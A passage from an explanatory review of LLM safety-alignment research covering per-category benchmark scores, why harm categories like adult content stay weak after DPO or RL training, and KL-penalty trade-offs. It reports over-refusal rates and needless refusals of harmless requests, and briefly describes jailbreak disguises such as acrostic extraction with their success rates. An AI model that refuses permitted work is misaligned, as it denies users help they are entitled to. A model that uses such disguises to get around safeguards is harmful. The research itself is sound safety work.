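Some individual results are too large for that explanation. Deniz and colleagues tested Grok 3 mini, which had an overall safety-alignment score of 94.0%. On one test with five categories, it scored above 90% in two and below 70% in the other three.

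The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 averaged 85.6% over nine safety tests, scoring at least 98.8% on seven of them but only 42.2% and 31.4% on the other two. The 4-billion and 122-billion versions had almost the same two low scores, so a thirtyfold increase in size did not remove the weakness. Those two tests have their own prompts and use outside moderation systems, from OpenAI and Google's Perspective project, to score the answers. The low scores could come from the models' behaviour on those prompts, a stricter scoring standard, or both.

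Needless refusals vary even more across categories than safety does. In the over-refusal tests, the average gap between the best and worst categories was 41.1 points, although small categories inflate this figure too. A model with a moderate over-refusal rate may therefore answer nearly everything on one sensitive topic and refuse many harmless questions on another.

Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested twenty commercial models against ten written policies, such as a ban on sexually explicit content, rather than an existing benchmark. Contreras used a platform from his or her own company, Aymara, to generate 25 prompts for each policy, and the models answered them in May and June 2025. The same proprietary model that wrote the prompts also scored the answers as safe or unsafe. An audit for inconsistent scoring left 226 prompts. A human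 rater who could not see the automatic labels agreed with them on 93% of a sample.

The average score was 73.2%, but the categories differed widely:

| Category | Mean of 20 models (%) | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7 | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| Malicious use | 91.8 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| Illegal activities | 84.6 | 52.0 | 100.0 |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0 | 8.7 | 100.0 |
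| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3 | 9.1 | 45.5 |

The results form a grid of 200 scores, one for each model in each category. Contreras's analysis of variance implies that the category accounts for about 64% of the variation among these scores, and the model for about 15%. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, which had the best average at 86.2%, scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation.

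Sexually explicit content has the widest range of scores, from 8.7% to 100%. At least one model scored 100%, so the low average may partly reflect developers' different views on what to allow.

Privacy is the weakest category here, whereas SACPO scored 94.1% on privacy infringement in the audit by Tran and colleagues. The two categories cover different things. One of the SALAD-Bench prompts asks for a named person's last known address. The Aymara policy also forbids impersonating real people and writing text falsely attributed to them. As Contreras acknowledges, developers may see such requests as creative or satirical, so many of the failures could be answers they meant to allow.

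The individual scores are also rough because only 22 privacy prompts remained after the audit. The best score, 45.5%, is 10 out of 22, with a 95% interval of about 27% to 65%. The average of 24.3% covers 20 models, so it is more reliable, at least for those 22 prompts.

The Chinese benchmark from Yang and colleagues has more prompts per model, and its results differ. They tested four large open models (Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5) with reasoning mode switched off. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 0.9% to 3.4% on the basic prompts and from 11.7% to 30.1% on the disguised prompts.

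Averaged over the four models, the unsafe rate on disguised prompts varied little between the seven harm categories, from 18.3% for illegal activities to 23.6% for "Other", with sexual and vulgar content at 23.0%. The method of disguise mattered far more. About 6% of answers were unsafe when the prompt forbade the usual refusal phrases, compared with 91% when the model had to extract a hidden answer from an acrostic. Each category includes prompts from all 21 methods, which may hide differences that would appear with plain requests, but the results suggest that large category gaps are not universal.

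Kimi had the highest unsafe rate overall and in six of the seven categories, but DeepSeek was worst on sexual and vulgar content, at 32.1%. That was about 7 points above DeepSeek's overall rate on disguised prompts. Kimi's weakest category was "Other", at 36.2%. A developer who chose DeepSeek over Kimi because of its better average would get a model that is less safe on sexual content.

Yang and colleagues also recorded whether an unsafe answer would be practically useful to someone who wanted to do harm. Illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe answers but the highest rate of practically useful ones, at 13.3%. Unsafe answers were more common in violence and terrorism, but only 7.7% of answers in that category were both unsafe and practically useful. A developer who ranked the categories by safety score alone would give illegal activities the lowest priority for improvement.

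Several other studies found that the weak category differs between models. In *HarmProfile* (2026), every model produced some harmful content in all 15 categories, but the categories with the most serious content varied by model. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), which tests models that process images as well as text, found that Gemma-3-12B did better than several closed models on sexual content but was weak on privacy violations. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that overall scores for Arabic models also hide critical weaknesses in particular categories.

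Neuwinger and colleagues found more agreement between models. They tested seven, from an 8-billion-parameter Apertus to Llama 70B, with prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Harm and misuse was the weakest broad category for all seven, even those that rarely failed. Unsafe rates in that category ranged from 0.5% to 17.0%. On a second set of prompts, from WildGuard, the weakest category was crimes. The prompts in a test can therefore determine which category looks weakest for the same models.

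## Why some harm categories stay weak after training

Under MD-Judge, SACPO scored 32 points lower on adult content than on its next-weakest category. Tran and colleagues checked the starting model and the training data for a cause but found no clear answer in either. Other studies point to what models learn from the examples, the loss function, or signals inside the network. Few of them compare harm categories directly, so much of the evidence is indirect.

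### The starting point

A poor starting point doesn't seem to explain why adult content stayed weak after training. The starting model did worse on four other categories: privacy infringement, persuasion and manipulation, illegal activities, and security threats. In SACPO, the share of unsafe answers fell by 83% to 94% in each of those four, but by only 37% in adult content. By Llama Guard 3's verdicts, five categories started out worse than adult content, and their unsafe answers fell by at least 89%, compared with 56% for adult content.

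Across all 16 categories, a category's rank before training is a weak predictor of its rank afterwards. The rank correlation between the starting model's MD-Judge scores and SACPO's is about 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Erosion of trust in public information had the best starting score but finished third from the bottom.

SACPO's safety run starts from the model produced by its helpfulness run, which may already have changed the scores in some categories. Beaver v1 had no such intermediate step but shows the same pattern. It scored between 79.1% and 90.1% on the four categories that started lowest, and 53.9% on adult content.

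Two categories that start with the same average safety rate could still respond differently to training. Suppose a model gives safe answers 30% of the time in both. In the first category, every prompt gets a safe answer on three attempts out of ten. In the second, three prompts out of ten always get a safe answer and the rest never do. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model produces, so it could strengthen safe answers on every prompt in the first category but on only 30% of prompts in the second.

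*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) provides evidence for this mechanism, though for harmful behaviour rather than refusals. In one training environment, two 7-billion-parameter base models learned a great deal of harmful behaviour, while chat models of the same size learned little or none. The paper's explanation is that, after earlier safety training, the chat models behaved harmfully too rarely for the new training to reinforce it. By the same logic, reinforcement learning can't strengthen a refusal that a model never gives. Checking whether this affects adult content would require many answers to each prompt, but Tran and colleagues based their safety scores on one answer per prompt.

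### The number and quality of examples

A category may also stay weak because the training data contain too few examples of it, or bad ones. Tran and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. For that dataset, Ji and colleagues generated prompts separately for each harm category, using written safety guidelines and sample prompts. Adult-related examples in the dataset are about as numerous as those in other categories.

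Tran and colleagues checked the quality of the response pairs by running MD-Judge on both responses in each pair and counting how often the one labelled safer also had the higher probability of being safe. That share was not particularly low for adult content.

This check can miss pairs in which both responses are unsafe. If the preferred response has a 20% probability of being safe and the rejected one has 5%, the label is correct and the pair passes, but both responses are probably unsafe. In adult content, training on such a pair would teach the model to prefer mild erotica to graphic erotica, without giving it an example of a refusal. If these pairs were more common in adult content than in other categories, the category could stay weak despite having plenty of correctly labelled data. Counting the pairs in each category that contain at least one safe response would test this.

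The check also relies on MD-Judge to assign each pair to a category, which is hard to do reliably. Ji and colleagues report that their annotators assigned categories inconsistently. A classifier they trained on the finished labels found exactly the right categories for 71.3% of examples.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the finding that the data are balanced. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the prompts of ten earlier safety datasets into 44 categories. Fraud, sexually explicit content, social stereotypes and system intrusion were over-represented. Self-harm had only about a third as many prompts as fraud, and crimes against animals and violations involving personal information were also scarce. Many categories had too few usable prompts across the ten datasets for a balanced test, so Xie and colleagues wrote new ones until each category had ten, for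 a total of 440.

Both findings can be true because the ten datasets are tests, whereas Tran and colleagues examined training data. Even if training data had the same skew, it would not explain SACPO's results, because SACPO is weak on adult content, although sexual content was among the most common categories in the tests, and strong on privacy, although personal information was among the rarest.

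With a skewed test, developers may also miss a weakness in a category with few prompts. In OpenAI's experiments with safe-completions, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), more than half of the safety prompts concerned illicit activity, and the rest covered erotic content, hate and sensitive information. An overall average would mostly reflect the illicit prompts, so OpenAI also compared the categories separately. GPT-5 was safer than the earlier model o3 in all four, though by different amounts.

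### Surface features instead of the harm

Even good examples don't show a model why a response is unsafe. In Dai and colleagues' data, a response counts as safe only if it is free of all 14 kinds of harm, so a fraud tutorial and an explicit story are both labeled unsafe. A model can fit such labels partly by learning words and topics that often accompany harm. It may then refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, and it may answer a harmful request that lacks those words and topics.

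Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, looked for this problem within one kind of harm, hate speech. They call it the "selective safety trap", in which a model protects some groups well but leaves others exposed to the same kind of abuse. Their test has 43,961 disguised requests, in English and Portuguese, for hateful text about 16 minority groups. The English part covers 13 groups and the Portuguese part nine, with about 2,000 requests per group in each language. They ran it on 14 models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models of several sizes. Three judge models voted on each response, and the majority verdict matched human annotators on 90.5% of a sample.

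Within one model, safety scores differed by up to 42 points between groups. For the groups in both parts of the test, the table shows how far each score was from the average for that language.

| Group targeted | English (points) | Portuguese (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
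| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| People with disabilities | −8.1 | −4.1 |

In English, the models also protected Mexicans much better than Chinese people, although both are frequent targets of xenophobia. Brito and colleagues conclude that models memorize protections for groups prominent in American public debate rather than learning a general concept of hate.

Larger models were safer on average, but their safety varied more across groups. Between the 1.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the average safety score rose from 2% to 16%, and the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 points. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because scores can't vary much when nearly all of them are close to zero. But the spread also grew relative to the average, from about a fifth of it to almost two-fifths. Factors other than size also matter, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama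 3.2 had a higher average (36%) and a slightly smaller spread (5.9 points) than the larger Qwen3 model.

There are two reasons to be careful with these differences. Brito and colleagues built the requests from existing hateful texts, using a different set for each group. If the texts about disability were subtler than those about race, models would do worse on disability even if they treated all groups alike. The test also has no harmless requests, so a model that refused to discuss Black people at all would appear to protect them perfectly.

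Two training experiments in the same study suggest that safety can transfer to groups and disguises left out of the training data. In the first, Brito and colleagues used DPO to train the small Llama model to prefer refusals over its own hateful answers, leaving out all examples about Native Americans. The model's safety score on that group still rose from 32% to 73%. In the second, they left out the type of disguise that the model handled worst, and its score on that type rose from 6% to 39%. Without harmless test prompts, however, it is hard to say whether the model learned a broader concept of hate or just learned to refuse more often.

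Transfer from one minority group to another is also a much smaller step than transfer from fraud to adult content. Requests for help with fraud or hacking often mention a crime or a victim. The question about sexual bondage that Tran and colleagues quote mentions neither and reads like friendly conversation. A model that had learned to refuse mainly when a crime or victim is mentioned would fail to recognize it as a question to refuse. This explanation would fit SACPO's results, but it is a guess.

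### The loss function

The way DPO uses its examples may also be part of the problem. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue from its gradient that it is poorly suited to teaching refusals. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that an example makes to the model. For a pair with a refusal and an unsafe answer, DPO pushes the refusal up and the unsafe answer down, and multiplies both pushes by the same weight:

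weight = 1 / (1 + exp(z)), where z is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss.

At the start of training, z is 0 and the weight is one half. As the model increasingly favours the refusal, z grows and the weight shrinks towards zero. But z depends only on the gap between the two responses, which can grow when the unsafe answer becomes less likely, even if the refusal becomes no more likely.

For example, take an unsafe answer of 200 tokens and a β of 0.1. If training makes each token about 22% less likely, the answer's log probability falls by 50, so z is 0.1 × 50 = 5 and the weight drops to 0.7%. The pair then has almost no further influence, even though the refusal may be no more likely than before. The model could give one of the many other unsafe answers to the same prompt that aren't in the pair. With a β of 0.025, the same change gives a z of 1.25 and a weight of 22%, so a weaker KL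 penalty keeps the pair influential for longer.

Zhao and colleagues also object that DPO does not directly penalize responses outside the training pairs, so an update meant to favour a refusal can also raise the probability of an unrelated response. Their alternative trains the model on refusals directly, so the push towards refusing never fades, and uses a separate term to make harmful answers less likely. Another term trains on ordinary harmless examples to preserve the model's usefulness. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the method made the models much harder to manipulate into unsafe answers. However, Rafailov and colleagues found that a model's output can degenerate without DPO's fading weight.

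DPO can make the preferred response less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely. The loss still improved because the probability of "Never" fell by a larger factor than that of "No".

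The cause is how a model represents words as vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, and DPO moves the model along the difference between them. Subtracting one from the other cancels much of their shared negative meaning. The remaining vector can point towards words with an unrelated or even opposite meaning.

The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They developed a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses in a preference pair are. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

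Category gaps could arise if the paired responses are more alike in some categories than in others. Two love scenes that differ only in explicitness probably resemble each other more than a phishing email resembles a refusal to write one. Averaging the similarity score within each category would show whether adult-content pairs are unusually alike.

DPO can't be the whole explanation, though, because the beaver models learned through reinforcement learning and are weakest in the same category as SACPO.

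Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues also found uneven results after reinforcement learning in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026). They compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received additional reinforcement learning for safety, and measured how much computation it took to get harmful answers from each. Safety training made the model considerably more robust against requests for harassment and bullying. For cybercrime and illegal activities, however, getting harmful answers took less computation with the safety-trained version than with the original. In the safety-trained version, reaching a 50% success rate took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

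Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that imbalanced training data caused this pattern, and they cite Xie and colleagues as evidence that safety fine-tuning datasets are skewed. But the datasets Xie and colleagues counted were used for testing, not training. Imbalanced data may still be the reason, but showing that would require counting the examples used to train this model.

### Harm signals inside the model

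A model might also stay weak in a category because it doesn't recognize the requests as harmful. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined this inside three chat models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Park and colleagues compared the activations for harmful prompts with those for harmless prompts on nearly the same topic. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless prompt asks for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes.

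They used 100 such pairs for each of 11 harm categories and averaged the differences within each category to get its harm signal. They got a general harm signal from another 100 pairs drawn from all the categories. They then removed the part of each category's signal that pointed in the same direction as the general one. They call the remainder the category residual, and it represents what is specific to a category such as fraud or adult content.

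To find out what the residuals do, Park and colleagues added them to the models' activations during harmless requests and measured three effects:

- **Judging harm.** They asked each model whether the request could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence changed the most answers to yes in all three models. The order of the 11 categories was also very similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.
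- **Refusing.** They checked whether the model now refused the harmless request. Here the models agreed less, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. The residual for adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen, but ranked only fifth in Llama.
- **Strengthening the general signal.** Most residuals made the activations in later layers more similar to the general harm signal, and did so more than random changes of the same size.

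The categories therefore appear to feed a shared harm signal, but that signal doesn't translate directly into refusal. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of requests the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of requests. The residual for illegal activity raised harm judgments by 5.1 points and led to refusals in 7.1% of cases. With about 100 requests, these rates amount to roughly one and seven refusals, respectively. A second set of 100 requests gave similar results.

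If these findings apply to other models, a model that is weak on adult content probably detects the harm but fails to refuse. But Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt, so their signals come from cases where safety training had worked. The signal may be much weaker for adult-content prompts that a model wrongly answers. A small residual for a category also doesn't mean that the model fails to detect the harm, because the general signal may already cover it.

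### What developers can predict

Some low scores follow from the developer's rules. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on SORRY-Bench and found that GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult topics but refused every request for explicit sexual content. This matches the rules OpenAI published in May 2024, which allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica. Gemini and Claude models refused nearly all requests for advice on adult topics.

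A developer can therefore expect its model to score low wherever a test forbids something the developer's own policy allows. Almost all the categories seem possible to cover, since in 41 of the 44 at least one model refused all ten prompts.

Developers can also find some problems in the data before training. Razin and colleagues' similarity score identifies preference pairs that are likely to backfire. Sampling several answers to each prompt would show where a model never refuses, which leaves reinforcement learning with no refusals to reinforce.

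None of these checks shows which category will end up weakest. Tran and colleagues suggest that some categories may be harder to train than others, and that training on one may affect the rest. Results from another model are only a partial guide, because the category signals that led to refusals differed between the three models Park and colleagues studied. Even repeating a method on the same model family can give different results, as it did for beaver v2 and v3 on adult content under MD-Judge. Developers therefore need to retest every category after each round of training, including those that were safe before.

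## What the KL penalty and training length change

A developer can strengthen safety training without changing the data, either by lowering the effective KL penalty β/λ or by training for longer. An invented example shows how a lower penalty affects a weak harm category.

Suppose a model can respond to each prompt in only two ways, with a refusal or with a direct answer. The log-odds of refusing are log(probability of refusing / probability of answering). Log-odds of 0 mean that the model refuses half the time, −1 means 27%, and 3 means 95%. The exact solution of the training objective then gives

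log-odds of refusing = reference model's log-odds + m / (β/λ),

where m is the learned safety margin, the difference in learned safety between refusing and answering that prompt. The table shows the resulting refusal rates for three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Reference log-odds | Margin m | No safety training | β/λ = 0.1 | β/λ = 0.05 | β/λ = 0.025 | β/λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
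| Well-covered harm category | −1 | 0.4 | 27% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak harm category | −1 | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% | 100% |
| Harmless prompt | −4 | 0.05 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 12% | 73% |

With a KL penalty of 0.1, the model handles the well-covered category but still answers half of the harmful requests in the weak one. Cutting the penalty to 0.025 raises the refusal rate there from 50% to 95%. But the same setting applies to every prompt, so refusals of harmless requests also rise, from 3% to 12%. If a service receives a million requests, with 1,000 in the weak category and the rest harmless, the change prevents about 450 unsafe answers and adds about 90,000 needless refusals.

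Dividing by a smaller penalty multiplies every margin by the same factor. The share of harmless prompts the model refuses once the weak category is fixed therefore depends on the ratio between that category's margin and the margin on harmless prompts. If the weak category's margin were also 0.05, raising its refusal rate to 95% would make the model refuse half of all harmless prompts. To get a better trade-off, a developer would have to change the margins themselves.

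Tran and colleagues derive the same relation for single tokens. It holds by definition, because they define learned safety as β/λ times the change in log probability. The example assumes that the margins stay the same when the penalty changes. This may not hold in real training, because with a smaller penalty, the model must move further to learn the same margin, and a short run can end before it does.

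### Four penalties and three training lengths

Tran and colleagues tested both settings on adult content, the weakest category in their audit. They trained the copy of Alpaca-7B for helpfulness with β = 0.1, and then for safety with four values of β/λ, including 0.025. For each value they used 100, 200 and 300 iterations, which gave 12 models. The safety data were 26,872 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. If training used all eight of their workstation's processors, each iteration covered 256 pairs, so 100 iterations were about one pass through the data and 300 were almost three.

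Lowering the KL penalty and training for longer both raised the safety score for adult content. Lowering the penalty had a much larger effect, and the gains from longer training often levelled off. Safer models tended to be less helpful, and helpfulness could drop a lot when β/λ was small.

The model with β/λ = 0.025 and 200 iterations was less helpful than the published SACPO model, with a helpfulness win rate of 59% compared with 68%. Tran and colleagues report its full category scores only after a correction to its output, which they say left safety about the same. The corrected version scored 76.5% on adult content, about 21 points more than SACPO. Without the correction, the model declined the question about sexual bondage as too personal, but it also recommended that someone have a professional refill their grandfather's fountain pen.

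The sweep covers one small model, and Tran and colleagues appear to have trained each combination only once. With 204 adult-content prompts, a difference of a few points between neighbouring settings could be due to chance. The general pattern is more reliable because it also appeared when Llama Guard 3 replaced MD-Judge.

### Corrupted text and safety scores

Some models trained with a small KL penalty for many iterations produced corrupted text, including long strings of Greek letters and Russian words. In one example, a user asks whether they may touch the model's body without permission. The model refuses in one clear sentence and then prints a long row of line-drawing characters.

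The DPO loss has no separate reward for fluent text, so fluency depends on the model staying close to the reference model. When the KL penalty is weak and training continues, probability can move to text that resembles neither response in a preference pair.

Corruption also makes the safety score harder to interpret. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models on harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Two of the tasks called for only a multiple-choice letter or a yes or no. Some models carried this format over to the harmful questions and gave one-character replies.

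Such incoherent replies are useless to anyone planning harm, yet Llama Guard 3 classified many of them as unsafe. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the judged rate of harm rose with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think Llama Guard 3 failed because these exchanges were unlike its training data. A model that can no longer write coherently can therefore appear to have become less safe.

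Llama Guard 3 was also one of the two judges in the sweep, so it may have underrated the most heavily trained models. The size and even the direction of any error are uncertain, because a refusal followed by symbols differs from a single letter, and nobody has run the same check on MD-Judge. Measuring perplexity for each of the 12 models would show which safety scores to distrust.

### What longer training adds

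In the opening example, the penalty sets the point that training approaches, and the number of iterations determines how close the model gets. At β/λ = 0.1, a fully trained model refuses 50% of requests in the weak category, and more training can't raise that. At 0.025, a model that has learned only half of each margin refuses 73% of those requests and 5% of harmless prompts. This model is identical to one fully trained at 0.05. As long as all margins grow at the same pace, stopping early has the same effect as raising the penalty, so neither offers a better trade-off.

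In practice, margins don't all grow at the same pace. Longer training gives the model more chances to learn the pairs it still ranks incorrectly, which DPO weights most heavily. A smaller penalty makes the model move further on every pair, including those it already ranks correctly. Longer training could therefore help a weak category whose pairs are hard to learn, if those pairs are labeled correctly.

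The fading weights also help explain the plateau. In a simplified case where z, the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, grows at a rate proportional to the pair's weight, z eventually grows with the logarithm of training time. Tripling the iterations then adds only about 1.1 to z, while dividing β by four quadruples the difference in log probability needed to reach a given z. Real training is more complicated because every update affects many pairs at once.

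Longer training also risks over-optimization, in which the model fits the preference labels better while its answers get worse. Each pair normally has a single label, so the model can always reduce the loss by separating the two responses a little more, even after it ranks them correctly. It can also memorize individual pairs on repeated passes.

Training length also affects safety when the training data have nothing to do with safety. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the task data and then improved. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been at the start.

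KL divergence may be a better guide to over-training than the number of iterations. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five models for safety, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics for one or two passes at a wide range of learning rates. Both safety and helpfulness fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. Helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models at about 0.3 per token, which means that a typical token in the fine-tuned model's output was about 35% more likely than it was before fine-tuning. The threshold may be different for safety training, because KL divergence doesn't measure the direction in which a model has moved.

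### Updating the reference model during training

In ordinary DPO, the reference model stays fixed, so the pull towards it grows during training. Some methods periodically replace the reference model with the current one. This makes the two models identical again, so z returns to zero and each pair regains its full influence.

In the exact solution, one stage of training multiplies a response's probability by exp(g/β), where g is its safety. If a second stage starts from the result and learns the same g, it multiplies the probability by exp(g/β) again. After three such stages, the total factor is exp(3g/β), the same as for a single stage with a penalty of β/3. Three stages at β = 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one stage at about 0.033.

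In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) combined such updates with a curriculum, which orders the training examples from easy to hard. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose original safety training others had removed. Each example paired a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. To rate a pair's difficulty, they had the model answer the prompt before this training and checked which of the two responses its answer more closely resembled. They sorted the pairs into three stages. Each stage began with its easiest pairs and gradually added harder ones, and after each stage the current model became the new reference model.

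The table compares this method with simpler ones. The harmful compliance rates are averages over the three models and three sets of harmful prompts that differ from the training data.

| Method | Reference model | Order of pairs | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Fixed | Random | 23.5 |
| Sequential | Fixed | Easy to hard | 19.3 |
| Growing pool | Fixed | Easy pairs first, harder ones added | 13.9 |
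| Stages only | Updated twice | Random within each stage | 19.1 |
| Full method | Updated twice | Growing pool within each stage | 9.9 |

All five methods used β = 0.1 and the same number of training steps, except that the full method used fewer steps for Yi. The full method widened the average gap in log probability between safe and unsafe responses to about 2.5 times that of standard DPO, and the gap jumped visibly when the reference model changed. That is close to the factor of three in the calculation, although each stage here used different pairs. The share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly rose by only one to three points, so most of the extra widening came from pairs that standard DPO already ranked correctly.

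A weaker effective penalty might explain part of the safety improvement, and Kumar and colleagues did not try standard DPO with a smaller β. It probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the stages-only method had the same updates but lowered harmful compliance by just 4.5 points, while the growing pool with a fixed reference model lowered it by 9.7.

Kumar and colleagues grouped together the harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. In this group, harmful compliance fell from 29.7% with standard DPO to 7.5% with the full method, compared with a fall from 16.5% to 4.4% in the better-covered categories. The absolute drop was larger where training data were scarce, but both rates fell by about three-quarters. The rate for adult content fell by only about half, from 19.3% to 9.3%. This category was slightly safer than the average for all prompts with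 standard DPO, but less safe than average with the full method.

Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2% for both standard DPO and the full method. This seems to contradict the trade-off in the sweep, but XSTest is an easy test, and Kumar and colleagues did not measure a helpfulness win rate. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The Yi model also showed signs of over-optimization. Its answers got slightly worse with five passes through the data in each stage, so Kumar and colleagues cut the number to four.

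### A theorem on fine-tuning

The experiments so far leave open whether a trade-off between safety and other abilities is unavoidable. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) approached this question mathematically in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. Their theorems concern a later stage than the sweep, when someone fine-tunes a safety-trained model for a task such as coding.

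They measure performance by log loss, the average of −log(probability) over the target answers. The safety gap is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest possible loss, and the capability gap is the same quantity for the task data. The original safety data are often unpublished, so the person fine-tuning the model uses substitute safety data and minimizes

loss on task data + λ · loss on substitute safety data,

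where λ is again the weight on safety. Two assumptions are needed. Log probabilities must stay within some bound C, and the model must be able to reproduce the target answers to every prompt exactly. Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove two results:

- The safety gap is at most a term proportional to 1/λ, plus terms that grow with the difference between the original and substitute safety data.
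- The capability gap is at most λ times a sum over the prompts that occur in both datasets. Each prompt contributes its share of the safety data, multiplied by the KL divergence between the safety answers and the task answers to it.

For example, suppose one in ten safety prompts also occurs in the task data, and the divergence between the two sets of answers is 2 for each shared prompt. The capability gap is then at most 0.1 × 2 × λ = 0.2λ. Doubling λ halves the 1/λ term in the limit on the safety gap and doubles the limit on the capability gap.

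Chen and colleagues also analyse a method that uses no safety data but keeps the model's weights within a distance ε of the original ones. They assume that the losses change smoothly near the original model, so the safety gap can grow by at most ε times the steepness of the safety loss. The capability gap shrinks by at least an amount that depends on the slope and curvature of the task loss, provided ε allows a large enough step.

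These theorems give only upper limits on the gaps, so they do not prove that safety and capability must conflict. Proving that a trade-off is unavoidable would require a lower limit that no method could beat. The upper limits can also be very loose. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 1% has a log probability of about −460. If C is 460 and λ is 1, the 1/λ term, 2C/λ, allows a safety gap of 920.

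The theorem on the capability gap also can't account for refusals of ordinary requests that aren't in the safety data. If the two datasets share no prompts, its limit is zero, because the theorem assumes that the model learns each answer without affecting other prompts. In the opening example, helpfulness falls only because training on harmful prompts also gives a harmless one a small margin.

In experiments with Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues found a trade-off curve, and the capability gap was smallest for a coding dataset that had little in common with the other data. However, they used Orca, a collection of general instructions, in place of safety data. The experiments show how two fine-tuning goals compete, but Chen and colleagues did not measure refusals or harmful answers.

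Training can also prepare a model for later fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues maximise the lowest average reward that any model within a set KL distance of the current one could have, instead of the current model's own average reward. For small distances ρ, this is roughly the average reward minus √(2ρ × the reward's variance), so the training favours consistently good responses over a mix of very good and bad ones. In their tests, models trained this way kept much more of their safety after further fine-tuning.

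### A KL penalty on safety tokens only

A KL penalty on the whole vocabulary holds back useful changes along with harmful ones. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that such a penalty either failed to preserve safety during later fine-tuning or kept the model from learning its new task. Their method, PACT, applies the penalty to the 50 or so tokens that matter most for safe responses.

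To find these tokens, they had the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B respond to harmful prompts. At each position, they compared the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens with those of the base model. The tokens with the largest average increase included "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or" and a comma. When they raised the scores of all 50 during generation, the share of harmful prompts with unsafe answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking the tokens instead raised the share to 41.5%, while changing random tokens made little difference. They did not repeat this on harmless prompts, so the model may have reached 0.5% by refusing nearly everything.

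PACT also changes the reference model's input. If the fine-tuning data contain a harmful answer, a reference model given the request and the beginning of that answer may predict a harmful continuation, so matching its predictions gives little protection. Wang and colleagues therefore blend in the predictions it makes when given only the answer so far. The blend matters most for the first few tokens, where refusals usually begin. This fits the finding by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, that safety training mainly changes the early positions of a response.

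Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B to classify news stories, with 10% harmful examples mixed into the data. Each row of the table adds one part to the row above.

| KL penalty | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT (%) | Harmful compliance, HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 89.3 | 36.7 | 73.0 |
| Safety tokens only | 88.5 | 25.9 | 69.0 |
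| More weight on the most important ones | 89.2 | 18.9 | 51.5 |
| Reference predictions without the request | 88.7 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Less blending at later positions | 89.1 | 5.8 | 13.5 |

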